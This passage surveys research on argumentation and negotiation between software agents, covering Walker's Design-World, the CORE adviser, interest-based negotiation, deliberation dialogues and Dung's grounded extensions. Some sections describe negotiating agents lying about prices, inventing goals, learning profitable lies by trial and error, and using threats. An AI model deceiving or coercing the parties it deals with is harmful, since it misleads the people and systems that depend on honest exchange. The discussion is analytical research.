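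Walker suspected that such reminders help listeners whose memory and reasoning are limited, and tested this in a simulation called Design-World. Two artificial agents had to furnish a two-room house, with up to four items in each room. Each agent owned 12 items worth between 10 and 56 points, and both knew all the values at the start. They took turns proposing items. An agent that could think of something better rejected the proposal and made a counterproposal. Silence counted as acceptance.

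Each agent kept every fact it stored but could search only a limited distance from its current place in memory, where it had put the latest facts. Recent or often repeated facts were therefore easier to find. Walker varied the distance to create agents with small, medium and large working memories, and ran 200 conversations for every combination of memory size, task and speaking style. The score was the value of the finished plan minus the effort both agents spent sending messages, making inferences and searching memory.

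In each comparison, Walker set agents that said only what was necessary against conversations with one kind of extra remark. These are the effects of the extra remarks when messages and thinking cost nothing:

| Extra remark | Task | Small memory | Medium memory | Large memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of the item proposed | Every valid item scores | No difference | No difference | No difference |
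| The value of the item proposed | Agents must also agree on the reasons | Better | Better | Better |
| An earlier choice of the same colour | Both must notice matching pairs within a room | Better | No difference | No difference |
| An earlier choice of the same colour | Both must notice matching pairs across rooms | Better | Better | Better |
| A consequence, such as no longer having the green rug | Every valid item scores | Worse | No difference | Better |
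| A consequence, such as no longer having the green rug | One invalid step ruins the plan | No difference | Better | Better |

Reminders didn't help the most forgetful agents in the easy task, although Walker had expected them to. A reminder takes up working memory, and if an agent has little of it, the reminder can push out the fact that the agent owns a usable chair. Reminders did help agents with large memories, for reasons Walker had not predicted. These agents could find so many old facts that they sometimes relied on an outdated one and tried to use a rug they had already placed. They could also see several possible matching pairs, and a reminder ensured that both agents had the same pair in mind.

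Whether stating values helped also depended on the penalty for sending messages. When each message lost the agents 10 points, stating values in the easy task hurt agents with small or large memories. In the task where agents had to agree on their reasons, it still helped those with small or medium memories but became a net loss for those with large ones.

The task that required shared reasons is the closest to settling a conflict. In Walker's example, a union and a company agree on a shorter working week, the union because it means more overtime and the company because it lowers insurance premiums. If the premiums change, only the company has a reason to withdraw. Two agents that agree on both the action and the reason are more likely to revise their plan in the same way when circumstances change. The simulations don't test this directly, since the agents never had to revise a finished plan.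 The agents also used one speaking style throughout and did not check whether the listener had forgotten anything.

### What people do with a proposal they reject

Chu-Carroll and Carberry wanted a program that could carry on the kind of disagreement Sidner's language could record. Chu-Carroll first examined how people handled proposals that their partners did not immediately accept, in 3,377 turns of conversation about three tasks:

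| Task | Turns | Rejected, then modified | Rejected and discarded | Listener unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking air travel | 1,899 | 39 | 2 | 6 |
| Planning rail freight | 1,000 | 44 | 1 | 3 |
| Choosing a film | 478 | 45 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 3,377 | 128 | 5 | 29 |

People modified 96% of the proposals they rejected. When a customer suggested a 4:30 flight that had sold out, for instance, the travel agent offered one at 4:10 with a connection in Dallas. This counted as a modification because it served the same purpose and fit what the two had already said about the trip. This definition is broad enough to include a completely different flight, but the result still shows that people usually kept working on the same part of the plan.

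In the 29 uncertain cases, the listener asked for more information. Fifteen times the listener mentioned a fact that seemed to count against the proposal and waited for the speaker to deal with it. For example, when one person said the film *Crimson Tide* was too violent, a friend asked whether that person hadn't liked *Red October*. Seven times the listener only asked why, once the listener did both, and six times the listener expressed doubt without indicating what would help. Most of the uncertain cases came from the film conversations. Chu-Carroll and Carberry suggest that this is because the participants were equals and had no clear standard for a good choice.

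### Proposals about proposals

They derived a cycle from this study and called it Propose-Evaluate-Modify. One agent proposes actions or beliefs for the shared plan. The other evaluates them and, if it disagrees, proposes a modification. The first agent then evaluates the modification and may propose a change to it, so one cycle can contain another.

In one of the rail freight conversations, for example, a planner proposes loading a tanker car with oranges. The partner objects that oranges need a boxcar. This objection is itself a proposal, for a belief that would show the plan to be faulty. The planner rejects it and insists on a tanker. The partner then argues that tankers are for orange juice, which the two of them would have to make first. The planner realises that there is no juice yet, accepts the point, and asks where the oranges are. By accepting this argument, the planner also accepts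 the earlier objection and gives up the original plan, so the conversation can return to the oranges.

The agents may change a proposal only after both agree that something is wrong with it. Chu-Carroll and Carberry, in *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues* (1994), consider it uncooperative to alter a joint plan without the other's consent. Their program therefore starts an argument when it has a correction to make but the user does not yet agree that the plan is faulty. It searches for something to say that would change the user's mind.

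The 1994 program dealt mainly with proposed actions. It advised university students on courses, and it checked whether an action would serve its purpose, whether the student could carry it out, and whether the program knew of something substantially better. To compare courses, it multiplied the strength of each of the student's preferences by how closely the course matched it, from 0 for no match to 3 for an exact one, and added the results. In one example, the student strongly prefers classes between 10 and 5 and likes formal languages:

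| Preference (strength) | CS601: match | CS601: points | CS621: match | CS621: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets between 10 and 5 (6) | 3 | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Moderate difficulty (2) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy workload (3) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Covers formal languages (5) | 3 | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | | 43 | | 29 |

If the student proposed CS621, the program would suggest CS601. Unlike the scores in bargaining, the scores here are all meant to represent the student's interests, and the program has no preferences of its own to trade against them.

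### CORE and the four levels of a conversation

For disagreements about facts, Chu-Carroll and Carberry built a program called CORE, short for "conflict resolver". It too played a university adviser. It represented a conversation on four levels. Suppose a student wants to satisfy the seminar requirement and asks who teaches CS689:

- The domain level holds the plan the student will eventually carry out, here to take CS689 as a seminar.
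- The problem-solving level holds the steps for constructing that plan, such as finding out who the teacher would be.
- The belief level holds what the two participants need to agree on, including that the student wants a seminar and who teaches CS689.
- The discourse level holds what they say to reach that agreement, in this case a statement and a question.

CORE uses the levels to decide whether a disagreement matters. A belief at the top of an argument affects the plan, while the beliefs beneath it only support that belief. If CORE agrees with a student that a certain professor will teach a course, it does not correct the student for believing so for the wrong reason. Walker's example of the union and the company is a reason to be careful with this rule in plans that agents may have to revise later.

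### Accept, reject or ask

CORE gives every belief one of five strengths: warranted, very strong, strong, weak or very weak. The strength depends on where the information came from, how much the speaker should know about the subject and how confidently the speaker stated it. CORE combines evidence using a simplified form of a belief-revision method that Galliers developed after her thesis.

A piece of evidence consists of a fact and a link from the fact to the conclusion, and it is only as strong as the weaker of the two. Suppose CORE is certain that a professor has gone on leave, but only weakly believes that professors on leave never teach. The leave is then weak evidence that the professor isn't teaching. CORE checks the student's evidence before it judges the student's main claim, and if that evidence rests on other claims, it checks those first.

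In one example, CORE suggests that Dr Lewis teaches CS682. The student replies that Lewis does not, because Lewis is going on sabbatical in 1998. Lewis has been at the university for six years, which CORE treats as weak evidence for a sabbatical, but does not have tenure, which it treats as strong evidence against one. The student's statement counts as strong evidence for the sabbatical. The combined evidence slightly favours the sabbatical, but not enough to meet CORE's threshold for accepting it, so CORE remains uncertain.

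CORE next works out whether the answer would make any difference. It judges the main claim once as if it had accepted all the uncertain evidence, which gives an upper bound, and once as if it had rejected all of it, which gives a lower bound. Since the student offered the uncertain evidence in support of the claim, only six combinations are possible:

| Upper bound | Lower bound | What CORE does |
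|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Accepts the claim without asking |
| Reject | Reject | Rejects the claim without asking |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Asks about the claim itself |
| Accept | Uncertain | Looks for information that would confirm the evidence |
| Uncertain | Reject | Looks for information that would refute the evidence |
| Accept | Reject | Looks for either |

For Lewis, CORE would accept the claim at the upper bound and remain uncertain at the lower bound, so the sabbatical is worth asking about. If the student had offered several uncertain facts, CORE would have searched for the smallest set of them that could settle the matter, starting with those it was closest to accepting.

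How CORE asks depends on what keeps it from accepting the student's claim. If a single fact is the only obstacle, it mentions that fact and lets the student respond. If it lacks the student's reasons, it asks for them and adds any evidence it has against the claim. Otherwise it expresses doubt. Here the only obstacle is that Lewis has no tenure, so CORE asks the student whether that is true.

The student might answer that Lewis's tenure came through yesterday, which would correct CORE's information about Lewis. Or the student might say that Lewis has special permission to leave early, which would mean that Lewis could take a sabbatical without tenure. Either reply could lead CORE to accept the student's original claim, and the conflict would then end before any negotiation began, as *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* notes. The student might also agree with CORE and withdraw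 the point about the sabbatical, or ask whether CORE is sure, which would start another round of questions within this one.

### Who teaches CS821?

When CORE rejects a claim, it has to choose what to dispute and how much evidence to give. In another example, a student says that Dr Smith isn't the professor of CS821, and then asks whether Dr Jones doesn't teach it. CORE interprets this as a main claim, that Smith does not teach the course, and a supporting claim, that Jones does. CORE accepts that if Jones taught the course, Smith would not. But it believes that Smith teaches it and Jones doesn't, so it rejects both claims.

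To list the candidates, CORE starts with the main claim and works down through the student's support for it. It keeps only what it has rejected, and stops following a line of support when it reaches something it accepts. The claims about Smith and Jones both remain on the list.

CORE checks whether it could convince the student of the supporting claim that Jones does not teach CS821. It has very strong evidence that Jones will be on sabbatical in 1998, and professors on sabbatical don't teach. Jones's field is compilers and CS821 is a database course, which is also strong evidence. CORE predicts that this evidence would convince the student.

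To choose what to dispute, CORE then predicts what the student would think about Smith after giving up the belief about Jones. CORE has no record of any other reason for the student to doubt Smith, so it predicts that the student will then accept that Smith teaches the course, and it disputes only the claim about Jones. If it had predicted that this would not be enough, it would have evaluated disputing the main claim directly, and then disputing both. If it had rejected several pieces of the student's support, it would have ranked them by their effect on the student's belief and added them one at a time to the claims to dispute until it predicted success.

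CORE begins with the student's reasons because the student has just mentioned them, and returning to them after arguing about the main claim would be awkward. Removing a mistaken reason also leaves the student with fewer doubts.

CORE first considers saying only that Jones does not teach the course, but it predicts that this will not convince the student, who seemed fairly sure. It then looks for the smallest set of reasons that would. One option is to say that Jones is on sabbatical, but CORE judges that the student expects Jones to be on campus and may not believe this either. It therefore adds that Jones received tenure in 1997, which makes a sabbatical more likely. Citing Jones's field would also be enough on its own.

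When several sets of the same size would work, CORE prefers the one it is most confident about, then the one the student is least likely to know already, then the one that needs the fewest statements. Here it chooses by confidence, and replies that Jones is not the professor of CS821, is going on sabbatical in 1998 and got tenure in 1997. It doesn't mention Smith, because it expects the student to draw that conclusion.

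### How students judged the replies

Chu-Carroll and Carberry tested CORE with a questionnaire. Each of five short dialogues came with a description of what CORE knew and five possible replies. One was CORE's, and the others came from altered versions of its methods, for example one that gave every available reason. The order was random, and the judges did not know which reply was CORE's. Ten of the 12 students they asked, all in computer science or linguistics, returned the form. They rated each reply from 1 (terrible) to 5 (very good) and ranked the five in order of preference:

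| Dialogue | CORE's average rating | Average for the other replies | CORE's place among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information, 1 | 3.5 | 2.43 | 2nd |
| Asking for information, 2 | 3.9 | 2.58 | 1st |
| Resolving a conflict, 1 | 3.0 | 2.85 | 3rd |
| Resolving a conflict, 2 | 3.6 | 2.95 | 2nd |
| Resolving a conflict, 3 | 3.8 | 2.65 | 2nd |

CORE always did better than the average alternative, but it came first only once. In the first conflict dialogue, the student argues that Dr Seltzer does not teach an artificial intelligence course, because Seltzer is going on sabbatical and specialises in networks. CORE's reply denies both reasons and gives one argument against the sabbatical, but it never says that Seltzer teaches the course. The judges preferred a reply that said Seltzer teaches it and disputed everything the student had got wrong, and another that gave three arguments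 against the sabbatical. But in the other two conflict dialogues, they preferred replies with less evidence than CORE's.

Chu-Carroll and Carberry could not find a consistent explanation for these preferences. In all but one case, the preferred replies disputed the same belief as CORE's. The test therefore gives some support to CORE's choice of what to argue about, but less to its choice of how much to say. Walker found that the right amount to say depended on the listener's memory and on the task, which suggests one reason why a fixed rule might fail. CORE assumes that users can recall everything they know, so it favours new evidence over reminders.

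In the questionnaire, outsiders judged written replies. None of them held the mistaken belief that CORE was trying to correct, so the test could not show whether CORE's arguments change anyone's mind.

### What CORE takes for granted

CORE relies on its partner's honesty. It gives confident statements more weight than hesitant ones and treats users as the better authority on their own preferences. That is sensible with a student who wants to graduate, but an agent that wanted the depot's van could exploit it by stating a false deadline with complete confidence. CORE could resist only if it had other evidence about the deadline, because its rules don't account for what a speaker might gain from being believed, which Galliers's agents could at least consider.

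CORE also needs a good picture of what the user believes, which it builds from the user's earlier remarks and from assumptions about what people generally believe. Suppose the student doubts that Smith teaches CS821 because of something Smith said in the corridor. CORE's argument about Jones could then be correct and still leave the student unconvinced about Smith. The cycle allows a partial recovery, since the student can object and mention the conversation, which CORE can then evaluate. But CORE couldn't handle misunderstandings such as a student failing to see why tenure mattered and answering "So what?"

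The system's designers supplied all its knowledge: 29 objects, 14 rules about what counts as evidence for what, and 43 recipes, which are templates for carrying out actions. Twenty-five of the recipes covered general problem-solving and did not depend on university courses. To argue that the method would work elsewhere, Chu-Carroll and Carberry analysed published conversations about pensions and library books and showed that its rules could account for each turn if the speakers held certain plausible beliefs. This supports the claim that the method is general, but people still had to supply those beliefs.

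Finally, CORE was designed to advise a person, who would carry out the plan. It started from a finished four-level description of what the user meant, rather than from English sentences, and produced the content of a reply in logical form. Two artificial agents could skip some of this work by sending each other their evidence and its strength directly, and CORE would then have less need to guess what its partner believed. The agents would still need to agree on what counts as strong evidence, and if they still disagreed after sharing all of it, CORE's method could not help them further. Chu-Carroll and Carberry do not address disagreements that the participants cannot resolve. In the depot, CORE's method suits a dispute over whether the second van is working. If the dock closes at 10:00 and only one delivery can succeed, the agents no longer share the goal that the method assumes.

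### Later planning systems

At the University of Rochester, Allen, Nate Blaylock and George Ferguson developed models of collaborative problem solving that covered choosing goals, carrying out plans and dropping plans that stopped working, as well as making plans. Agents may need to talk at any of these stages. *Managing Communicative Intentions in Dialogue Using a Collaborative Problem-Solving Model* (Blaylock, 2002) treats the purpose of an utterance as the change it is meant to make to the collaboration. Blaylock argued that most work on recognising a speaker's intentions still assumed a master-slave relationship, and so could not explain conversations in which either participant may take the lead.

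Cohen and Galescu (2023) describe Eva, a working spoken dialogue system built on the same tradition. Eva infers what the user is trying to do, looks for obstacles and plans ways around them. In one conversation, a user asks whether there are any covid vaccination centres nearby. Eva infers that the user wants a vaccination and gives directions to a pharmacy. It also asks the pharmacy whether it has any vaccine, because the user's plan would fail without it. When Eva asks for the user's age and the user asks why, Eva answers from its own plan that it needs to check whether the user is eligible.

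Eva and its user can also settle details together. Many dialogue systems at the time left it to the user to supply an appointment time. Eva's user can instead ask for the earliest time on Monday, and accept once Eva finds that this is 9:00. A trained language model translates what people say into logical form, a step that CORE's designers had left to other programs. But someone still has to describe to Eva the actions possible in each new field.

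Eva takes on a user's goals unless they clash with goals or duties it already has. Philip Cohen, its co-designer, had proposed a very similar rule with Levesque three decades earlier, and Galliers criticised that earlier rule with the story of Willie and the beer. Under such a rule, the system has a reason not to help when goals clash, although it could instead start a discussion about which goal should take priority.

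## From 1998: revealing the goals behind a demand

In the planning dialogues of the 1990s, the participants began with a common goal and told each other what they knew. Bargaining agents had goals of their own and exchanged only offers, so each learned what the other wanted but not why. Such a negotiation can fail even when a deal is possible.

*An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a customer who wants to rent a car for four days. The customer will pay at most $250 and the agency won't take less than $300, so they can't agree on a rental price. The agency then asks what the car is for. The customer needs to get to a conference in Sydney and had assumed that flying would cost too much. The agency offers a plane ticket for $250, and the customer takes it. If the agency earns $100 on the ticket, it makes as much as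 it would have by renting out the car at its full asking price of $400.

In interest-based negotiation, agents reveal the goals behind their demands and look for other ways to meet those goals. Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced the idea as advice for human negotiators, and Iyad Rahwan adapted it to artificial agents in his 2004 doctoral thesis. Interest-based negotiation is a form of argumentation, in which agents exchange reasons and counter-reasons under rules that determine which claims are accepted.

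### The picture and the mirror

An early worked example comes from Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (1998). Two home-improvement agents both need the same nail:

| | Picture agent | Mirror agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hang a picture | Hang a mirror |
| Owns | Picture, hammer, screw, screwdriver | Mirror, nail |
| Way it knows to hang a picture | Hammer and nail | None |
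| Way it knows to hang a mirror | Screw and screwdriver | Hammer and nail |

Both agents follow the same rules. An agent that knows only one way to reach a goal sets out to get everything that method requires. It believes what other agents tell it and gives them anything they ask for that it doesn't intend to use itself.

The picture agent asks the mirror agent for its nail and explains that it wants to hang a picture, that its only method takes a nail, and that the mirror agent has one. The mirror agent looks for a counterargument and replies that it wants to hang its mirror, that its only method also takes a nail, and that it can't use a nail it has given away.

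The picture agent now knows what the nail is for, which a bare refusal would not have told it. It knows another way to hang a mirror, so it replies that a screw and a screwdriver will do and offers both, since it doesn't need them. The mirror agent adds this method to its beliefs. Because it now knows two ways to hang a mirror, the rule that made it insist on the nail no longer applies, and it can't reconstruct its objection to giving the nail up. It gives up the nail, which would not have been enough anyway because it had no hammer, and asks for the screw and screwdriver.

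Parsons and colleagues say that one argument *rebuts* another if it attacks the conclusion, and *undercuts* it if it attacks a step in the reasoning. An agent accepts a proposal when it can neither rebut nor undercut the argument for it. The first two arguments about the nail rebut each other and are equally strong under these rules, so the mirror agent will probably prefer the one that serves its own goal. The third argument breaks the deadlock because it contains a fact the mirror agent didn't have.

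If neither agent had known about screws, the exchange would have ended in a stalemate. The picture agent also could not have worked out its offer under either of two other common ways of linking an agent's beliefs to its intentions. Parsons and colleagues expected agents that explain themselves to reach agreement more quickly, but they had not yet built the agents to test this.

### Goals, plans and the price of a deal

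To test the idea, Pasquier and colleagues needed an exact model of what agents want and why. In their model each agent has one top goal, and a list called *sub* gives the ways of achieving every goal:

sub ⊆ G × 2^(G ∪ Res)

G is the set of goals, Res is the set of resources, and 2^(G ∪ Res) is the set of all possible collections of goals and resources. Each entry in the list pairs a goal with one collection of smaller goals or resources that would achieve it, so a goal with several entries can be achieved in several ways. At the depot, one entry might pair "medicines at the clinic by 10:00" with a van and a driver, and another might pair it with a motorcycle courier. An agent builds a plan by picking one entry for each goal until only resources are left.

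Both agents know the whole list, but each keeps its own goal and valuations private. The cost of a plan P to agent i is the total value that i places on the resources the plan needs:

cost_i(P) = Σ val_i(x), over every resource x that P needs

An agent knows what its own resources are worth to it, but it may badly misjudge what other resources are worth. It starts with the plan whose resources it thinks are worth the least in total, and tries to get whatever that plan needs from the other agent.

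In a proposal, agent i asks agent j for a set of resources W, offers a set V in return, and adds a payment m, which is negative if i wants to receive money. The proposal is worth val_i(W) − val_i(V) − m to agent i, and m + val_j(V) − val_j(W) to agent j. Neither accepts a deal that would leave it worse off, so a suitable payment exists only if

val_i(W) − val_i(V) ≥ val_j(W) − val_j(V)

The left side is the most agent i would pay, and the right side is the least agent j would accept. For the rental car these are $250 and $300, so the condition fails. Offers and counteroffers change only m, which does not appear in the condition, so better bargaining can't help. Talking about goals can help because it may change which resources the agents ask for or how much they think those resources are worth.

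### Asking why

The agents in this model bargain first, using a version of the monotonic concession protocol in which each new offer goes halfway towards the other agent's. If they fail, they try *reframing*, in which one agent asks about the other's goals and suggests another way to reach them:

- The first agent asks why the other wants the resources it has requested.
- The second names the goal one level up and says how it plans to achieve it. It can also decline, for example when it has already named its top goal.
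- The first agent works out every plan for that goal. If it thinks one of them is cheaper than the other agent's plan, it says so. If it finds several, it suggests the one that would earn it the most.
- If it finds none, it can ask why the other agent wants that goal, or end the exchange.

An agent that receives a suggestion believes it. It lowers its estimates for the resources it would have to obtain for the new plan and raises those for the old plan until the new plan's total is slightly lower. Then the agents bargain again.

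Pasquier and colleagues work through an example with 20 resources. Agent A has three possible plans, and the two agents' valuations give them different costs:

| A's plan | What A needs from B | Cost by A's estimates | Cost by B's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Three items | 1,209 | 999 |
| Plan 2 | Two items | 1,156 | 1,195 |
| Plan 3 | Nothing | 1,200 | 1,036 |

Agent A starts with plan 2 and asks for two of agent B's items. B's cheapest plan needs four of A's items. A values B's two items at 802 and its own four at 833, so it wants at least 31 in money to make the swap. B values A's four items at 819 and its own two at 859, so it wants at least 40. Each expects the other to pay, and the bargaining fails.

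Without reframing, both agents move on to their next-cheapest plans. A carries out plan 3 alone, at a cost of 1,200. B's other plan needs three of A's items, but A wants at least 1,039 for them and B will pay at most 1,035, so B never reaches its goal.

But the agents could have made a deal from the start, with A swapping the three items B needed for the three in plan 1. On their original estimates, a payment from B of between 192 and 210 would have let B reach its goal and left A better off than with plan 3. They never discuss this swap, because plan 1 is A's last choice and A has no reason to mention it.

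With reframing, B asks why A wants the two items, and A names the smaller goal that they serve. B knows no cheaper way to achieve that goal, so it asks why A has it, and A names its top goal. B estimates that plans 1 and 3 would both be cheaper than plan 2. It suggests plan 1 because A would have to get three items from B, while plan 3 would earn B nothing. A's revised estimates put plan 1 at 1,191 and plan 2 at 1,192. The agents then agree on the swap, with B adding a payment. B reaches its goal, and A's plan costs 1,191 instead of 1,200.

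### How much reframing helped

Pasquier and colleagues could not prove mathematically how reframing would affect such negotiations, so they ran simulations. Each agent with a goal had four plans, and there were 32 resources in all, each worth between 50 and 500 to its owner. The other agent's estimates were wrong by a fixed percentage, which the researchers varied from −70% to +70% in steps of 5. For each of the 841 combinations of the two agents' errors, they generated 100 problems and ran each one twice, once with bargaining alone and once with reframing as well. That made 168,200 negotiations for each of three scenarios:

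| Scenario | Agent | Extra goals reached per 100 negotiations | Saving on the plan | Extra gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one agent has a goal | Buyer | 2.2 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| | Seller | – | – | 10.1 |
| Both have goals, but only B can ask and suggest | A | 4.2 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| | B | 0.2 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Both have goals, and both can ask and suggest | A and B together | 8.1 | 67.6 | 16.1 |

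The figures for extra goals are net of negotiations in which only plain bargaining succeeded. The savings on plans come from cases where the agent reached its goal with both methods.

On average, reframing helped slightly. In the last scenario, each agent reached about four more goals per 100 negotiations and saved about 34 units on its plan. For comparison, four resources of average value would cost about 1,100 units. The differences are statistically significant, but with this many runs even tiny differences would be.

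The benefit of reframing depended heavily on the agents' mistakes about each other's resources. A buyer that overvalued the seller's resources made such a good first offer that the seller accepted it immediately, so reframing never began and the buyer never learned that it could have paid less. A buyer that undervalued the seller's resources never got a deal by bargaining alone. When the seller also undervalued the buyer's resources, reframing let the buyer reach its goal in 13.4 more negotiations per 100.

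That last figure is hard to reconcile with the reported average of only 4.3 for all buyers that undervalued the seller's resources, whatever mistakes the seller made. Both figures can be right only if reframing harmed buyers whose sellers overvalued the buyer's resources, but Pasquier and colleagues found no case in which a buyer did worse with reframing. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

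When both agents had goals, reframing sometimes did harm. In one example, each agent has three plans, and plain bargaining succeeds once both have moved on to their third. With reframing, B tells A after the first failure that A's third plan is actually the cheapest. A tries it immediately, while B is on its second plan, and the bargaining fails. By the time B gets to its third plan, A has gone back to its first, so they never try their third plans at the same time.

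Giving advice could also hurt the adviser. In the scenario where only B could make suggestions, B reached 1.8 fewer goals per 100 negotiations when A undervalued B's resources and B overvalued A's. Each suggestion led A to reconsider all its plans, while B discarded one of its own after every failure and ran out. Occasionally, a series of suggestions made an agent cycle through the same few plans, so the researchers programmed the agents to detect this and return to plain bargaining.

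Reframing also took more messages. Plain bargainers negotiated at most four times, once for each plan, while reframing added questions and answers and often led to more bargaining. Pasquier and colleagues considered the number of possible plans a more serious obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the number of alternatives for each goal. Agents that only bargain also have this problem.

In their simulations, Pasquier and colleagues assumed that the two agents' plans never used the same resource, so the agents could disagree about prices but couldn't have a conflict like the one over the nail. They also assumed that both agents knew every way of achieving every goal, whereas the mirror agent didn't know about screws. The results are therefore evidence that asking about goals can correct mistaken beliefs about prices, but they don't show how often it would help two agents that both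 need the same van at 8:00.

### When the other agent takes advantage

When an agent reveals its goal, the other agent can exploit that information. Pasquier and colleagues describe a version of the rental example in which cars are cheaper than flights but flights earn the agency more. An agency that hears about Sydney too early might hide its cars or raise its lowest price for them. The agents in the simulations therefore reveal a goal only after bargaining has failed, and only one level at a time. When both have goals, they question each other in parallel so that neither gains an advantage from the order.

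These precautions don't stop an agent from lying. Suppose the customer is willing to pay $250 for the car and thinks a flight would cost $350, and the agency falsely says that flying is cheaper. The customer follows the rule for revising estimates, raising the figure for the car to about $300 and lowering the figure for the flight to just below that. If the agency then refuses every offer for the flight, the customer goes back to the car, now willing to pay the agency's lowest price. An agent could also invent a goal or hide a real one.

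Pasquier and colleagues assumed that agents would be honest and trust each other, on the intuition that this benefits both, and planned to relax this assumption later. They could not prove that honesty was always an agent's best choice, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein had for some ways of sharing deliveries. But they found no case in which an agent could clearly work out from what it knew that it would gain by breaking the rules. They argued that the same complexity that kept them from proving honesty best would also keep an agent from planning a profitable lie.

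This gives some protection against an agent that has to calculate in advance whether a lie will benefit it, but less against one that can learn by trial and error, over thousands of negotiations, which lies work.

The mirror agent is just as easy to deceive, because it believes whatever it hears. The picture agent could get the nail by claiming that a screw will hold the mirror when the mirror is too heavy for it.

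Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, assumed instead that agents might be untruthful, so their agents evaluate each message before believing it. They also studied threats and promises. In one example, a robot on Mars asks another to dig for a mineral, and the other refuses. The first robot then threatens to break the other's antenna, or promises to help move its equipment the next day. The speaker is attaching a penalty to refusing or a reward to agreeing, whereas the speaker in the screw example told the listener about a better way to reach its goals. The listener therefore has to judge whether the speaker would carry out the threat or promise. Rahwan classed this kind of work as an extension of bargaining.

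Threats give an agent another reason to be careful about explaining itself. Kraus and colleagues point out that a threat works if it endangers a goal that matters to the listener. If the pharmacy agent explains that a patient needs the medicines by 10:00, a hostile agent learns which delivery to threaten.

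## Around 2010: arguing over a joint plan

The two agents that argued over a nail each began with a demand and gave reasons for it. But agents that run one operation together may begin with an open question, such as how to make all of this morning's deliveries. Starting around 2000, researchers developed formal rules for discussing such questions, and by 2012 they had measured whether exchanging arguments helps agents repair conflicting plans.

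### Deciding together what to do

The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues by how they start, what each participant wants and what the dialogue is for. Three of their types can end in an agreement about what to do. In persuasion, a participant who already holds a position tries to get the others to accept it. In negotiation, by which they mean bargaining, the participants divide something scarce. In a *deliberation dialogue*, the participants discuss what to do.

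In *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001) offered what they believed was the first formal model of deliberation. Deliberators start without a fixed position on the main question. They may judge proposals by different standards, but they aren't trying to protect private interests, so sharing information helps them, whereas it can harm a bargainer. Hitchcock and colleagues call a discussion a negotiation if the agents are unwilling to share what they know or prefer.

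Some programs that seem to deliberate fail this test. TRAINS, a computer assistant for a rail-freight scheduler, assumed that the person and the program each arrived with their own plan and presented it to the other. Hitchcock and colleagues regard this as closer to two-way persuasion than to deliberation.

The best option may be one that no agent can justify alone. Suppose a parcel agent knows that a courier calls at the depot at 8:30 and then crosses town, and a pharmacy agent knows that today's medicines need no refrigeration, so any courier may carry them. Together these facts make a good case for sending the medicines by courier, but neither agent knows both. Designers often let an agent say only what it can already support with an acceptable argument of its own, and under that rule neither agent would suggest the courier.

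The model therefore lets an agent propose an idea without endorsing it. If the agent asserts the idea instead, the assertion goes into a public record, and the other agents can ask the speaker to justify or withdraw it.

A deliberation has eight stages: opening the discussion, sharing information, proposing options, considering them, revising them, recommending one, confirming it and closing. The participants must share some information before anyone proposes an action, but can then return to earlier stages as often as they like. In an example about the health risks of mobile phones, one participant proposes banning the sale of the phones. Another points out the economic cost, so the first suggests limiting their use instead. A third calls that impractical, and the first goes back to preferring a ban. This process lets participants discuss goals and standards at length before anyone proposes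 an action, whereas the Propose-Evaluate-Modify cycle starts from a proposal.

Every participant has to accept the final recommendation and then confirm it, so a single agent can block a decision. The rules don't specify which of the permitted messages an agent should send. Hitchcock and colleagues list the routines an agent would need to make that choice, such as one for revising a proposal after an objection, but they don't build them. They developed the rules further in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (2007).

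### When an argument stands

A discussion can produce a long list of claims and objections, and the agents need a rule for deciding which of them stand. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed a rule that ignores what the arguments say and looks only at which argument attacks which. Take three arguments from the depot:

- A: The parcel agent should take the second van at 8:00.
- B: The second van is under repair. This attacks A.
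- C: The garage's log shows that the van came back last night. This attacks B.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. It *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Here C defends A, because C attacks B and B is A's only attacker.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives the standard way to compute an acceptable set. For any set S, let Γ(S) be all the arguments that S defends. Start with the empty set and apply Γ repeatedly:

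E₀ = ∅, Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ)

The empty set defends only arguments that nothing attacks, so E₁ = {C}. Since C defends A, E₂ = {A, C}. The next round adds nothing, so the procedure stops with {A, C}, which is called the *grounded extension*. The parcel agent should therefore take the van, and the recorded reason is that the log refuted the only objection, that the van was under repair. With a finite number of arguments, the procedure always ends and always gives the same answer.

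If the pharmacy agent replies that its repair record is newer than the log, B and C attack each other. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. A more permissive rule uses *preferred extensions*, which are conflict-free sets that defend all their members and cannot be made larger. Here there are two, {A, C} and {B}, and the attacks alone give no reason to choose between them. Each separate conflict of this kind doubles the number of preferred extensions, so ten produce 1,024.

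Because the rule depends only on which arguments attack which, it can also fail when there are too many objections. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes a system that uses grounded extensions to choose between perspectives on an agent's past experience, and warns that a perspective that attacks everything leaves only mutual conflict. The system's three perspectives made no attacks for one test query but six for another. With six attacks, each perspective attacks both of the others, so the grounded extension is empty.

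### Disputing only what the plan depends on

Agents with the same goal may disagree about a plan because they hold different beliefs about the situation or about what an action will do. Belesiotis, Rovatsos and Rahwan argue that agents can feasibly compare all their beliefs before planning only if their knowledge is highly structured and limited to the task. Otherwise, finding every contradiction takes a lot of computation, and many contradictions are irrelevant to the plan.

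They therefore let a proposed plan determine what the agents discuss. In the protocol they developed in 2009 and 2010, one agent proposes a plan and its partner checks it. If the partner thinks the plan would fail, it disputes a belief the plan depends on. The two agents argue about that belief until one view prevails, then both adopt it and return to planning.

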